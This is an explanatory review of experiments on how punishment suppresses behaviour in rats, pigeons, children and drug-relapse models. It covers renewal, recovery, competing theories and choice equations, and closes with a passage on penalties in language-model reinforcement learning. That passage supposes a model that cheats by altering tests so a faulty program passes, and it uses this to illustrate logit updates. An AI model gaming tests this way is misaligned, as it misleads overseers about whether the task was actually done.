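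Silva and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of punishment could explain the disagreement. Every press turned on the dryers in the two experiments with better recovery, but in Silva's experiment a press could turn them on at most once every 30 seconds. Rats might notice the end of punishment more easily when it has been frequent, and so rebound more. But Figueira also punished every press, and those rats did not rebound, so this explanation could at most apply to milder punishers. The hot-air experiments had three to six rats in each group, so their results could also differ by chance.

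Individual rats also differ a great deal. Of the three that Silva shocked at 1.0 milliampere, one made 314 presses in extinction and another made 27. Before the shocks, the first rat had already pressed for food about two and a half times as often as the second, but in extinction it pressed more than eleven times as often. Silva suggests that some rats may be more sensitive to shock than others.

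## Does a punished response return in another place, at a later time or when reward resumes?

Boe and Church, Figueira and Silva tested for recovery in the box where they had shocked their rats, mostly while pressing the lever earned no food. A rat that doesn't press under those conditions might still press in a different box, after a longer wait, or once pressing earns food again.

Many learning researchers would expect a punished response to return, because they think punishment, like extinction, adds to what the animal knows and leaves the old learning in place. Marchant and colleagues class both as retroactive interference, in which later learning gets in the way of earlier learning. A punished rat has learned that pressing the lever produces food and, later, that it also produces shocks. Which lesson it acts on depends on the context, which includes the place, the time since training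 and whether food is present. On this view, the later lesson is tied more closely than the earlier one to the context in which the rat learned it, so it affects behavior less when the context changes.

Estes's theory also predicts that pressing will return in another place, but for a simpler reason. If shocks make a rat afraid of one box, it will press less in that box and more in a box where it has never been shocked. Renewal therefore can't show what the rat has learned about pressing unless the experimenter rules out fear of the box.

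### In a different box

In 2015, Bouton and Schepers trained rats to press a lever for food in one box and then shocked them for pressing in another. Jiménez, Vila and Aguilar (2023), in *Contextual renewal of an instrumental responses suppressed by punishment*, describe a strong renewal of pressing when the rats returned to the first box. In a further experiment by Bouton and Schepers, pressing also returned in a third box, where the rats had neither learned to press nor been shocked for it. Leaving the box where they had been punished was enough to bring pressing back, so the original training must have carried over to a new place better than the punishment did.

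Bouton and Schepers also controlled for fear of the box. They taught rats one response in box A and another in box B, then punished the first response in B and the second in A. The rats had now received food and shocks in both boxes, so neither box should have been more frightening than the other. In the test, each response returned only in the box where the rats had learned it. Fear of a box would have suppressed both responses in that box.

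In 2022, Bouton's laboratory compared punishment and extinction in 32 hungry male rats, using two sets of boxes. One set had black stripes on the walls and smelled of anise, while the other had blue circles, a different floor and a coconut smell. Half the rats trained in the striped boxes and half in the others. For six days, the rats pressed a lever in the training box in half-hour sessions, earning a pellet every 30 seconds on average. They spent as much time in the second box, without a lever, so that it would not be new to them later.

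Over the next four days the rats could press in the second box, under one of three arrangements:

| Group | Food for pressing | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Punished (12 rats) | As before | For pressing, about every 90 seconds at most |
| Yoked (12 rats) | As before | Whenever a punished partner received one |
| Extinguished (8 rats) | None | None |

Each shock was 0.5 milliamperes and lasted half a second. The yoked rats served the same purpose as the paired rats in Figueira's second experiment, and each received exactly as many shocks as its punished partner. They slowed down at first, but by the fourth day they were pressing about as fast as at the end of training, while the punished rats pressed less and less. A rat can evidently keep working where it gets shocked, as long as its own behavior does not cause the shocks.

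On the last day, every rat had ten minutes in each box with a lever that produced neither food nor shocks. The punished and the extinguished rats both pressed more in the training box than in the second box, and the difference was about the same for both groups. The yoked rats pressed equally in both boxes. Fear of the second box alone does not seem to explain why the punished rats pressed less there, because their yoked partners should have been afraid of it too.

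By the later sessions, pressing was also lower under punishment than under extinction, yet it returned no less after punishment. Here too, the depth of suppression did not predict how well it would last. However, the two groups had only twelve and eight rats, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in renewal. Renewed pressing can also remain well below its original rate.

Other ways of reducing a response give similar results. In omission training, a response cancels food that would otherwise have arrived. Nakajima and colleagues trained rats in one context and gave them omission training in another. Jiménez and colleagues report that the response reappeared when the rats returned to the first context.

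Jiménez and colleagues looked for renewal after punishment in people, which they say nobody had yet shown. University students played an online game in which they clicked on one of two weapons to destroy alien ships. Each type of ship required its own weapon. After twelve trials with each type of ship, using one of the weapons began to bring up a flashing red screen with the message that the player's own ship was taking damage. For half the students, the planet in view from the cockpit also changed at that point. In both groups, use of the punished weapon fell sharply while use of the other stayed the same. When the first planet came back, the students who had changed planets used the punished weapon again, and significantly more than those who had seen the same planet throughout.

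This agrees with the results from rats, but a warning on a screen is a very mild punisher. Like Thorndike's "wrong", it may have served mainly as information about what to click. The test was also brief, with one four-second trial for each ship and planet. (The article gives the number of students as 40, though its statistical tests imply 46.)

### After a week

The rats in the 2022 experiment also showed some spontaneous recovery between days. Both punished and extinguished rats pressed more in the first minute of a session than in the last minute of the previous session. The punished rats recovered more than the extinguished rats early on but less later. This comparison was unfair, though, because punished rats could still earn food in that first minute and extinguished rats could not.

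Bouton's laboratory therefore ran a second experiment with 16 new rats, all in a single box. After the same training and four days of either punishment or extinction, the rats spent a week in their home cages. When they returned to the box, pressing the lever produced neither food nor shocks. They pressed the lever more in the first minute back than in the last minute before the break, and the increase did not differ significantly between the punishment and extinction groups.

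The evidence here is weaker than for renewal. The researchers excluded one punished rat because it had pressed unusually often despite the shocks, so the result comes from 15 animals. The increase was statistically significant for the two groups together (p = 0.029), but they did not report a separate test for the punished rats. A week is also short compared with the months for which Masserman's cats refused food.

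All of these rats were male. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) reports that female rats react more strongly to shock at first but retain the suppression less well after an interval. If this holds for punishment, females should show more spontaneous recovery than the males did. But it may not hold, because the finding comes mostly from experiments in which the shocks did not depend on what the rat did.

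### When pressing earns food again

Renewal and spontaneous recovery were about equal after punishment and extinction, but reacquisition differed. Bouton's laboratory gave another 16 rats the same training followed by punishment or extinction, all in one box, and again excluded one punished rat that had kept pressing. The remaining rats then had three daily sessions in which pressing earned food as in training, with no shocks. The researchers compared these sessions with the same rats' first three days of learning to press.

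The rats whose lever pressing had been extinguished relearned it much faster than they had first learned it, while the punished rats relearned it at about their original speed.

Taken alone, this result could mean either that punishment had removed the habit or that the habit survived and something else slowed relearning. The renewal experiment favors the second explanation. Rats with the same training and punishment pressed again as soon as they were in a different box, which they could not have done if four days of punishment had erased what they had learned.

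The researchers had expected this difference because they regard food as part of the context. During extinction, a rat learns not to press without food available. When food returns, the situation resembles training more than extinction, so the old habit comes back quickly. A punished rat learns not to press while food is still available, so the presence of food does not take it out of the situation in which it learned to hold back.

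An earlier finding by Woods and Bouton supports this. Letting rats earn an occasional pellet during extinction made them slower to resume pressing when regular food came back. The rats had apparently learned that food could be around without pressing being worthwhile. Rey and colleagues found something similar with omission training, in which food is also present while the animal learns to hold back. Free pellets during a test revived responding less after omission than after extinction.

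The same reasoning may explain why five of Silva's six shocked rats returned to roughly their old rate of pressing once pressing earned food again. Silva had begun the shocks after the food stopped, so the return of food changed the context. If so, suppression should survive the return of reward better when the response is punished while it is still being rewarded, though nobody in this series compared the two arrangements directly.

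The punished rats may instead have relearned slowly because they pressed too rarely at first to find out that the shocks had stopped. This would have slowed them even if the presence of food did not matter as context. The renewal result does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the habit survives in both.

### Alcohol and cocaine

Much of the recent interest in renewal after punishment comes from research on addiction. Since 2002, experimenters have used the same two-context design to study relapse to drugs, with extinction in the second context. Marchant and colleagues object that people usually give up a drug because of the harm it is doing to their lives, and seldom because it has stopped working or become unavailable. In 2013 Marchant and others introduced a version in which pressing in the second context still delivers alcohol but sometimes also brings a shock.

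Rats also relapse in this version, both to alcohol and, in later experiments, to cocaine. As with food, shocks reduced the behavior only when they depended on pressing. Shocks delivered at random in the second context did not reduce drinking, and yoked shocks did not reduce cocaine use. A change in the animal's internal state can have a similar effect to a change of place. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues cite experiments in which rats that had stopped taking an opioid because of punishment started again after an injection of an opioid or a benzodiazepine, a type of drug that reduces anxiety.

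The drug studies also test whether relapse after punishment and relapse after extinction depend on the same parts of the brain. Researchers temporarily switch off a small region with an injection, or block one kind of receptor there, and see whether the rat still relapses. For several regions, the results were similar after both treatments. Switching off the lateral hypothalamus, which helps to control feeding and other motivated behavior, reduced relapse to alcohol after either treatment. So did blocking one family of dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Switching off the ventral subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus, reduced relapse to heroin after extinction and to alcohol after punishment, but this comparison involves different drugs as well as different treatments.

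The amygdala, which is important for learning about danger, is the exception. In 2018 Pelloux, Shaham and others compared the two treatments within the same experiments, after identical training with cocaine. They switched off either the basolateral or the central part of the amygdala, then tested the rats in both contexts. Marchant and colleagues summarize the effects on cocaine seeking:

| Part switched off | Where the rats were tested | After extinction | After punishment |
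|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral | Training context | Less seeking | More seeking |
| Basolateral | Second context | No effect | More seeking |
| Central | Training context | Less seeking | No effect |
| Central | Second context | No effect | More seeking |

After punishment, rats needed both parts of the amygdala to refrain from pressing where it had brought shocks. After extinction, they could refrain without either part. In the training context, the basolateral amygdala contributed to relapse in extinguished rats but restrained it in punished ones.

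Measuring brain activity alone would not have revealed this. During relapse tests with cocaine or alcohol, the basolateral amygdala is more active in the training context than in the second context, after either extinction or punishment. A region can be active because it is causing relapse or counteracting it.

Punishment and extinction have similar effects on behavior, but this does not mean that one process underlies both. Bouton's laboratory argued that equal renewal after the two treatments points to a similar mechanism. That may be right about what the animal learns, which in each case is to withhold a response in a particular context. But inactivating the amygdala has opposite effects on rats' behavior depending on which treatment they received. So far, researchers have shown this only for cocaine.

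Both kinds of relapse fit what often happens to people. Marchant and colleagues suggest that former drug users relapse at high rates after leaving prison or residential treatment partly because the penalties for using drugs applied only in those places. This is speculation based on experiments on rats, and returning to old friends and suppliers could also contribute to relapse.

### Children and adolescents in treatment

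Clinicians who have punished dangerous behavior in people with severe disabilities have found the same dependence on context. Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán (1974), in *Effectiveness of Several Suppression Procedures in Eliminating a High-Probability Response*, describe a fourteen-year-old Mexican girl with severe brain damage who kept putting leaves, paper, insects and other objects in her mouth and had nearly choked to death several times. They tried three punishments in turn at a university clinic.

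The first was time-out. Whenever the girl took an object from a table, the experimenters shouted "No!", took it away and put her in a dark room for a minute or two. Each time she took nothing for a whole session, they doubled the length of the next one, until she went two hours without taking anything. They then stopped using the dark room but kept shouting "No!", and she took only one object in five hours. But she began taking objects again when they left her alone and watched through a one-way mirror, and also when she was with other people.

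Since the effect seemed to depend on who was in the room, the experimenters next used electric shock, which did not require anyone to be present. At first an experimenter sat with her and offered a choice between food and inedible objects. When she reached for an inedible object, she received a half-second shock of about 1 milliampere to the ankle. She stopped choosing inedible objects after three shocks. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes, and over the next 90 sessions of 15 choices each, she never chose an inedible object while an experimenter was present.

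Those 90 sessions are good evidence that suppression can last a long time without further shocks, at least when there is food to choose instead. We can learn little from them about whether she had lost the habit, because once she was alone with only inedible objects, she took them again. Shocks then reduced this from four times in ten minutes to once. When the shocks stopped for two sessions, she took objects slightly more often than before. The experimenters then resumed the shocks and also gave her food for each minute in which she took nothing, and she took one object in seven sessions. When they stopped the shocks but continued the food, she took objects far more often than she had initially.

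Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán call this rise a punishment contrast effect, which Azrin and Holz had described in animals. It resembles Estes's compensatory recovery. Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán do not describe any sessions in this arrangement before the shocks began. The initial level seems to come from the first session with shocks, which may already have reduced the behavior. The later increase was probably too large for this to explain all of it, but we cannot tell from one girl's results how often such a rebound occurs.

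The third punishment was a slap, combined with food that the experimenters put in a cup on the other side of the room. By the end she was spending up to two hours alone without touching an inedible object. She touched none in three more sessions without slaps or food, so the suppression outlasted the punishment in that room, but it did not spread to her home. Her family failed to follow the instructions for punishing her there, and when the experimenters took over, they had to punish her twelve times on the first day but only once on the seventh. Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán concluded that punishment must occur in every setting where the behavior should stop.

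Birnbrauer (1968), in *Generalization of Punishment Effects*, had already reported a similar problem with an adolescent who bit people and destroyed things. Electric shock produced dramatic results at first, but its effects were "highly discriminated", meaning largely confined to the circumstances in which he had received shocks.

Behavior treated without punishment can also return in another place. Jiménez and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Kelley and others extinguished destructive behavior, such as hitting and biting, in four children while teaching them another way to get what they wanted. All four children became destructive again when they returned to the original setting. Clinicians who avoid punishment therefore still have to make sure the improvement carries over to the child's home.

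Boardman reported lasting improvement in a five-year-old boy whose own parents punished him in the places where he misbehaved. That result does not necessarily contradict these cases, because the girl in Mexico learned to associate punishment with a clinic and its staff.

### The dispute over clinical shock

A few clinicians still use contingent electric skin shock (CESS) to treat severe self-injury and aggression. The Association for Behavior Analysis International commissioned a task force on the practice. The *CESS Task Force Report* (2022) found that shock is no longer standard treatment and that clinicians use it rarely, for the most severe behavior, after reward-based methods have failed. It also concluded that the evidence "does not support a wholesale ban of the procedure". The association nevertheless adopted a position against any use of it.

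Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023), in *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, argue that the association put ideology ahead of evidence. All three work at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, which uses shock. Their main example is "Ms. A", whose records show 123,784 destructive acts and 5,354 forcible restraints by staff. She had injured staff 343 times, and 20 drug treatments and 329 variations of behavioral treatment had failed. They write that in 2019 shock "immediately eradicated" the behavior.

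Zarcone et al. (2020), writing just after the US Food and Drug Administration had banned shock devices for self-injury and aggression, argued instead that many other treatments work for severe behavior and that clinicians could avoid shock completely. Opponents of shock also cite a 2016 study by Greer and colleagues, in which people were taught to ask for what their problem behavior had been getting them. The training worked without punishment in all but one case. Blenkush and colleagues reply that those people were outpatients with an average age under eight, whereas one man who had recently started shock treatment at the center was over six feet tall and needed six to eight staff to restrain him. They add that none of the studies cited against shock compared it directly with the alternatives.

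Some opponents object to punishment whether or not the behavior comes back. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* reports the view of autism-rights activists that punishing people in treatment, especially with shock devices, is inhumane and harmful.

The case of Ms. A is evidence of rapid, deep suppression but not of elimination, because Blenkush and colleagues do not say whether staff later removed the device or how she behaved without it. Their account of the center's procedure also suggests that suppression can need maintenance. Staff begin by giving shocks without checking each incident first, so that punishment follows quickly. Once the behavior is rare, they check before each shock, which prevents mistakes but delays the punishment. If the patient gets worse, they return to the faster procedure.

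### After stronger shocks

The shocks in the 2022 experiments were moderate. The rats received at most about 20 in a session, at roughly a third of the current of Boe and Church's strongest shock. Renewal in these rats therefore does not rule out that a more severe punishment could destroy a habit.

Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues write that severe punishers suppress responding completely and permanently. They also write that punished behavior can reappear over time or when the context changes, and often returns quickly once punishment stops. Both statements could be true if they apply to punishers of different strengths. But the best-known evidence of lasting suppression after strong shocks comes from animals tested where they had been shocked.

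No well-known experiment seems to have tested renewal after intense shock. The nearest is Miller's experiment with two similar alleys, but Solomon does not report how strong its shocks were. A rough comparison is possible between Bouton's rats and the middle of Boe and Church's five groups, which both received shocks of a nominal strength of about 0.5 milliamperes. Boe and Church's rats never made up the presses they had missed in the box where they were punished, but Bouton's rats pressed again as soon as they were in a different box. The two laboratories used different schedules and equipment, so the shocks may not have been equally unpleasant. Still, the comparison suggests that a rat can fail to recover in the box where it was punished without having lost the habit.

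An experimenter could fill the gap by training rats to press a lever in one box, punishing them in another at each of Boe and Church's five voltages, and testing them in the first. If even the rats shocked at 220 volts pressed again, that would seriously weaken the case that strong shock eliminates the behavior. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might still be afraid of the lever.

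## Does punishment weaken the response itself or set something against it?

Bouton's rats pressed the lever again as soon as they were in another box, so they still knew how. Something must have kept them from pressing it in the box where they had been shocked. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations: fear, a competing habit of avoidance, a direct loss of the response's strength or value, and a loss of the motive behind it.

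### Fear

Estes proposed in 1944 that the rat becomes afraid of whatever comes before the shock and presses less because of that fear. If so, the press matters only because it determines when the shock comes, and pressing should return as the fear fades.

Estes admitted in 1967 that he had never explained why, on this account, fear should stop a rat from pressing. He had assumed that fear produces bodily sensations that were absent when the rat learned to press, so the situation no longer feels like the one it was trained in. But an unfamiliar stimulus disrupts behavior most the first time and less as the animal gets used to it, whereas the effect of punishment generally grows with repetition.

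A more serious problem is that suppression depends on whether the animal's own response causes the shock. In a 1956 experiment that Church describes, Azrin trained pigeons to peck a key for food on a three-minute variable-interval schedule. The key alternated between blue and orange every two minutes, and shocks came only when it was orange. Sometimes a peck triggered the shock, and sometimes the shock came at a set time whatever the bird was doing. The birds pecked far less when pecking triggered the shock. But in Hunt and Brady's experiment, suppression spread further in the rats whose shocks did not depend on pressing. Those rats also pressed less on days with no signal and no shocks.

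Neither experiment matched the number and timing of the shocks. Figueira and Bouton's laboratory later did so by giving each punished rat a partner that received the same shocks. Church had already pointed out a flaw in this design. Suppose it makes no difference whether pressing causes the shocks, but some rats are more sensitive to shock than others. If the partner is more sensitive, it stops pressing first, and the punished rat stops after a few more shocks. If the punished rat is more sensitive, it stops early, which also ends its partner's shocks, so the partner can go on pressing indefinitely. On average, the partners will press more, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it mattered whether pressing caused the shocks.

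Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, avoided this flaw by making each mouse its own partner. Eight mice could earn food from two levers, available one at a time for five minutes each. On one lever, every eighth press also brought a half-second shock of 0.3 milliamperes. When the other lever was available, the apparatus replayed the same shocks at the same times, regardless of what the mouse did. Over three days the mice pressed the punished lever less and less compared with the other, and their preference for the other did not fall below its pre-shock level.

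The sight of each lever was paired with the same number of shocks, so fear of the box or of the lever's appearance cannot explain the difference. Fear of the movement could explain it, because the feel of pressing reliably came just before a shock only with the first lever.

### A competing habit of avoidance

In 1947 Mowrer proposed that after a few shocks, a rat comes to fear the sensations of its own movements as it presses. The next time it starts to press, the fear rises, and the quickest way to end it is to stop. Relief then rewards whatever the rat does instead, a process now called negative reinforcement. Dinsmoor proposed a similar theory in 1954 but referred to unpleasant stimulation instead of fear, and Solomon also favored a two-stage account. In all three accounts, the habit of pressing stays intact and a new habit competes with it.

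One step in this theory has independent support. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that a signal for shock can act as a punisher, since rats press less if pressing turns the signal on. The theory explains why suppression can last long, since a rat that turns away whenever it begins to press never finds out that pressing is safe. Pressing should return only if the avoidance habit breaks down.

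But nobody had seen the competing response. Dunham (1971), in *Punishment: Method and Theory*, complained that experimenters inferred it from the absence of the punished response. He quoted Schuster and Rachlin (1968), who had asked "how can it be disproved?" about a theory whose critical events all happen inside the animal.

Dunham responded by measuring several activities at once. Nine gerbils had 30 minutes a day in a chamber with food, water and a strip of paper, and spent about 25 of those minutes shredding the paper, eating and drinking. Three then received 0.2-milliampere shocks for eating, three for shredding and three for drinking. The shocks repeated every two seconds until the gerbil stopped. They also made the gerbils bite the metal floor, so the experimenters timed the biting too.

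| Punished activity | Activity that rose above its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Eating | Shredding in all three gerbils |
| Shredding | Floor biting in all three |
| Drinking | Shredding in two, floor biting in one |

(Floor biting began only with the shocks, so its earlier level was zero.)

In every gerbil the punished activity fell and exactly one other rose, as a theory of competing responses predicts. But the punished activity fell quickly, while the other was usually disrupted at first and then rose slowly, so its increase came too late to have caused the suppression. In several gerbils the floor biting also faded while the suppression continued, which counts against Guthrie's simpler idea that the animal comes to repeat whatever the shock made it do.

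A defender of Mowrer could reply that the real competitor was something Dunham did not time, such as standing still. That may be true, but Schuster and Rachlin's complaint then applies again. Estes also objected that animals are often very slow to learn avoidance responses, even with shocks that would suppress a punished response within a few trials. He added that if punishment works by teaching avoidance, it is odd that the effect of the same shock depends so much on what the animal was originally working for.

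Estes thought that suppression of the punished response comes first and gives avoidance habits a chance to develop. In his view, these habits mainly delay or prevent the response's recovery.

### Direct weakening

The simplest theory is that punishment weakens a response as directly as reward strengthens it. A rat presses a lever, the consequence is bad, and the rat presses less. Thorndike's law of 1913 took this form, and Azrin and Holz (1966) and Rachlin and Herrnstein (1969) revived it. The theory easily explains why shocks work better when the response causes them, and it doesn't require a competing response that nobody has found.

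The view that punishment weakens the response itself makes different predictions about recovery depending on what the bad consequence is thought to change. In Thorndike's version, punishment weakens the connection between the situation and the response, which should stay weak until reward rebuilds it. But responding can recover without food, and it can return when the animal is moved to another box (renewal), and both findings contradict this version. In a more modern version, responding depends on its current consequences, so it should return when the shocks end.

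A recent experiment is evidence against the idea that punishment simply erases a response. In *Intentional control of instrumental punishment*, Varas, Dickinson and Perez trained rats to press two levers for the same reward, then added shocks for pressing one of them. Afterwards, in a separate procedure, one group received shocks paired with the reward, which makes shock less unpleasant, while another received unpaired shocks and rewards. In a final test without reward, the unpaired group still pressed the punished lever less than the other lever, while the paired group pressed both equally.

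Changing how the rats felt about shock was therefore enough to make them press the punished lever as much as one that had never been punished. They had apparently learned that pressing leads to shock, and held back only while they minded the shock. Varas and colleagues conclude that punished rats act on what they know about the consequence of pressing, and that neither a fear reflex nor an inhibited habit can explain the result. The evidence is strong against an inhibited habit but weaker against fear, because a rat that no longer minds shock might also stop fearing the lever that used to produce it.

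Direct weakening also has trouble explaining how punishment affects responses that animals learned in order to avoid pain. If a shock weakens any response it follows, it should weaken these too, but Estes noted that punishment often fails to suppress them and sometimes makes them more frequent. A supporter of direct weakening could answer that the animal has learned that responding prevents shocks, so a new shock may prompt it to respond again. However, that answer makes the effect of a shock depend on how the animal interprets it.

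### A competition of motives

Estes's 1967 theory starts from this difference between food-seeking and avoidance. He proposed that a response occurs only when a cue the animal has learned to respond to coincides with support from a motive such as hunger. He called this support "amplifier" input because it strengthens the cue's effect without determining which response occurs. Pain has its own motivational system, which supports fleeing and fighting and inhibits hunger when active.

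On this account, the shocked rat learns to anticipate pain when it meets the cues for pressing. The anticipation inhibits its hunger, and without enough hunger the cues no longer produce a press. The connection between lever and press is intact, and no other response has to replace the press. Estes called this a competition of motives rather than of responses.

The theory predicts that a signal for shock will inhibit a rat's motive when it is working for food but strengthen its motive when it is working to avoid shock. Experimenters had already found that such signals suppressed food-seeking and increased avoidance. Under the theory, shock can also lose its aversive effect when food regularly follows it, unless the shock is strong enough to suppress hunger completely. This fits what Varas and colleagues found decades later.

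Estes also worked out what should happen after the shocks end. For a rat running down an alley in separate trials, his rule was:

response probability after punishment = response probability without punishment × (1 − anticipation of shock)

Suppose that on some trial in extinction an unpunished rat would run with a probability of 0.60, and that the punished rat's anticipation of shock is 0.5. The punished rat then runs with a probability of 0.60 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. Later, the unpunished rat's probability of running has fallen to 0.20 and the punished rat's anticipation to 0.1, so the punished rat runs with a probability of 0.20 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18. The punished rat's probability is now close to the unpunished rat's but can never exceed it, because the multiplier cannot exceed one, so there should be no compensatory recovery in this arrangement.

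A rat that is free to press a lever at any time, by contrast, can stop pressing for long periods. While it isn't pressing, it doesn't learn that pressing is safe, which delays its recovery. It also doesn't learn that pressing no longer brings food. When its anticipation of shock fades, it still expects food, so it may press more than a rat that has already learned the food is gone. This extra pressing should appear early and be easy to see after mild punishment, but after severe punishment it may come so late that nobody observes it.

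This would explain why mildly punished rats made up their missed presses while Boe and Church's rats did not, without assuming that strong shocks erase anything. But it is only an illustration, because Estes drew his curves for free responding from computer simulations of groups of 100 animals and did not fit them to the rats' results.

The theory has most trouble explaining how selective punishment can be. If anticipating pain inhibits hunger, it should reduce all food-seeking. But Gregory and colleagues' mice kept working for food on a lever that came with just as many shocks. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, rats that received shocks for pressing one lever pressed the other lever, which gave the same food, more and more over six sessions. Estes could say that the animal anticipates pain only as it begins to press the punished lever, so its hunger drops only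 briefly. But he had criticized earlier theories for relying on processes that nobody had observed independently, and this brief drop in hunger would be another such process.

### Subtracting from one option or adding to the other

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with equations, by giving animals a choice between two punished options. They start from the matching law, which Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after watching pigeons peck two keys for grain. When each key pays on its own variable-interval schedule, the share of pecks on a key roughly equals its share of the rewards:

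B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the responses on the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards earned. Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, reviews two ways of adding punishers, P₁ and P₂, to the equation. Both need a conversion rate, c, for how many rewards one punisher is worth.

In direct suppression, punishers subtract from the value of the option that produces them:

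B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ − cP₁) / [(R₁ − cP₁) + (R₂ − cP₂)]

In competitive suppression, they add to the value of the other option, much as Mowrer's relief rewards doing something else:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ + cP₂) / [(R₁ + cP₂) + (R₂ + cP₁)]

If only one option is punished, both formulas predict a shift to the other. Their predictions differ when the two options have unequal rewards but equal punishers. *Reinforcement and Punishment in Behavioral Models of Signal Detection* (Lie and Alsop, 2007) gives the example of 175 rewards an hour on one option and 25 on the other. The table below adds the same number of shocks to each option, with one shock weighted the same as one reward (c = 1).

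| Formula | Shocks an hour on each option | Value of the richer option | Value of the poorer option | Share of responses on the richer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0 | 175 | 25 | 87.5% |
| Direct | 10 | 165 | 15 | 91.7% |
| Direct | 20 | 155 | 5 | 96.9% |
| Competitive | 10 | 185 | 35 | 84.1% |
| Competitive | 20 | 195 | 45 | 81.3% |

Subtracting 20 from each option removes a small share of the richer one's value but most of the poorer one's, so preference becomes more extreme. Adding 20 to each makes the options more alike, so preference becomes less extreme. The direct formula breaks down if an option's shocks outweigh its rewards, because the option's value is then negative.

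The early evidence for competitive suppression came from Deluty, who in 1976 gave three rats two levers with equal rewards. As he increased the shocks on one lever, the rats pressed the other more. But both formulas predict this shift when the rewards are equal.

In 1980 de Villiers ran an experiment that distinguishes between these two possibilities. Three pigeons could earn food about once a minute on one key and once every three minutes on the other, with equally frequent shocks on both. Two shifted toward the richer key at every shock intensity, and shifted further as the shocks grew stronger. The third shifted toward the leaner key at first, then toward the richer one like the others. A second experiment with three more pigeons gave mostly the same result.

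In the same year, Farley also found a shift toward the richer key. He then measured total responding on both keys. Competitive suppression implies that more shocks should increase this total, because a shock for pecking one key adds to the value of pecking the other. Instead, all six of his pigeons responded less as shocks increased.

Critchfield and colleagues extended the comparison to people in 2003. Students clicked a mouse to win eight cents at a time and sometimes lost eight cents. Equal losses on both options moved them toward the richer one, and more frequent losses moved them further. In another set of choices, the direct-suppression formula fit better than the alternative for all four students in one experiment and seven of nine in the next.

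This seemed to favor direct suppression, but a good formula should also do better than one that ignores punishment. Klapes and others reanalyzed the students' choices in 2018, using a more flexible matching law as the rival:

B₁ / B₂ = b (R₁ / R₂)ᵃ

The exponent a is sensitivity, or how strongly choice follows the rewards, and b is bias, a constant preference for one option. The direct formula beat this equation by only 7.5 points on a measure that also penalizes complexity, and by the usual rule, a difference of less than 10 is too small to decide between two models. But in Lie and Alsop's preliminary results, competitive suppression described students' answers better than the direct formula did. The students judged whether a display contained more blue or more yellow objects, with rewards for correct answers and punishment for errors.

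In *Punishment and dynamic choice*, Fontes and colleagues (2025) tested a modified version of direct suppression with seven reward ratios in each session. They first punished both responses equally often and raised the punishment rate over blocks of sessions. Punishment increased preference for the richer option, as direct suppression predicts, but the size of the shift did not depend on the punishment rate. In the table, by contrast, the shift more than doubles between 10 and 20 shocks an hour. In a second experiment, they punished one response more often than the other, which created a bias toward the less punished one. They concluded that both results challenge direct suppression.

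The best description so far may be that punishment is a separate factor multiplied with the other influences on choice, rather than something that weakens the response or opposes it. Klapes and colleagues (2025), in *A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies*, compared five models on 30 sets of human data, and the best fit came from a "concatenated" matching law, which multiplies factors in this way and so does not treat a punisher as simply a negative reward. In Klapes's 2020 dissertation, a punishment model of this type also did best with people, but not in a computer simulation whose punishers were probably too weak. All the human studies used mild punishers, such as small losses of money, so their results may not apply to strong shocks.

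### Mechanism and duration

These equations describe choice while punishment continues and have no term for past punishment. If the shocks stop, P₁ and P₂ become zero, and both formulas reduce to the matching law. Taken literally, direct suppression therefore predicts complete recovery. Predicting lasting suppression requires a further assumption, such as Thorndike's view that each punisher permanently weakens the response.

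An indirect mechanism does not guarantee that the response will recover, either. In both Mowrer's theory and Estes's revised theory, the rat keeps its habit of pressing the lever but may not press it again before the experiment ends.

Researchers often treated the question of whether punishment's effect lasts as the same question as whether punishment weakens the response directly. Skinner and Estes both took recovery of the response as evidence that punishment does not act as the opposite of reward. But recovery rules out only a permanent weakening, not a direct weakening that ends when punishment stops. The lasting suppression that Boe and Church found is evidence against the claim that the effect of punishment always wears off, but it fits fear, avoidance and direct weakening equally well.

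## What does a penalty change in a language model?

Psychologists had to infer from behavior whether punishment weakens the punished response or strengthens its alternatives. Researchers have less to infer with a language model, because developers choose the rule by which a penalty changes it. The usual rule both weakens the penalized response and strengthens its alternatives.

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

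In reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, and a program or a second model scores the answers. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. An answer's advantage is its score minus a baseline, such as the average score, and a negative advantage is a penalty.

### One penalized answer

Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass a set of tests. It has a 70% chance of cheating by altering the tests, a 25% chance of honestly fixing the program, and a 5% chance of doing something else. The model computes a number called a logit for each of these outputs, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so an output with a higher logit is more likely.

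Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the change in each logit after the model has produced one output:

Δz = η × A × (s − p)

Here Δz is the change in an output's logit, and p is that output's probability before the change. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and A is the advantage. The value of s is 1 for the output the model produced and 0 for every other output. The table shows what happens if the model cheats once, with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1.

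| Output | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 0.70 | −1 × (1 − 0.70) = −0.30 | 0.58 |
| Solves honestly | 0.25 | −1 × (0 − 0.25) = +0.25 | 0.36 |
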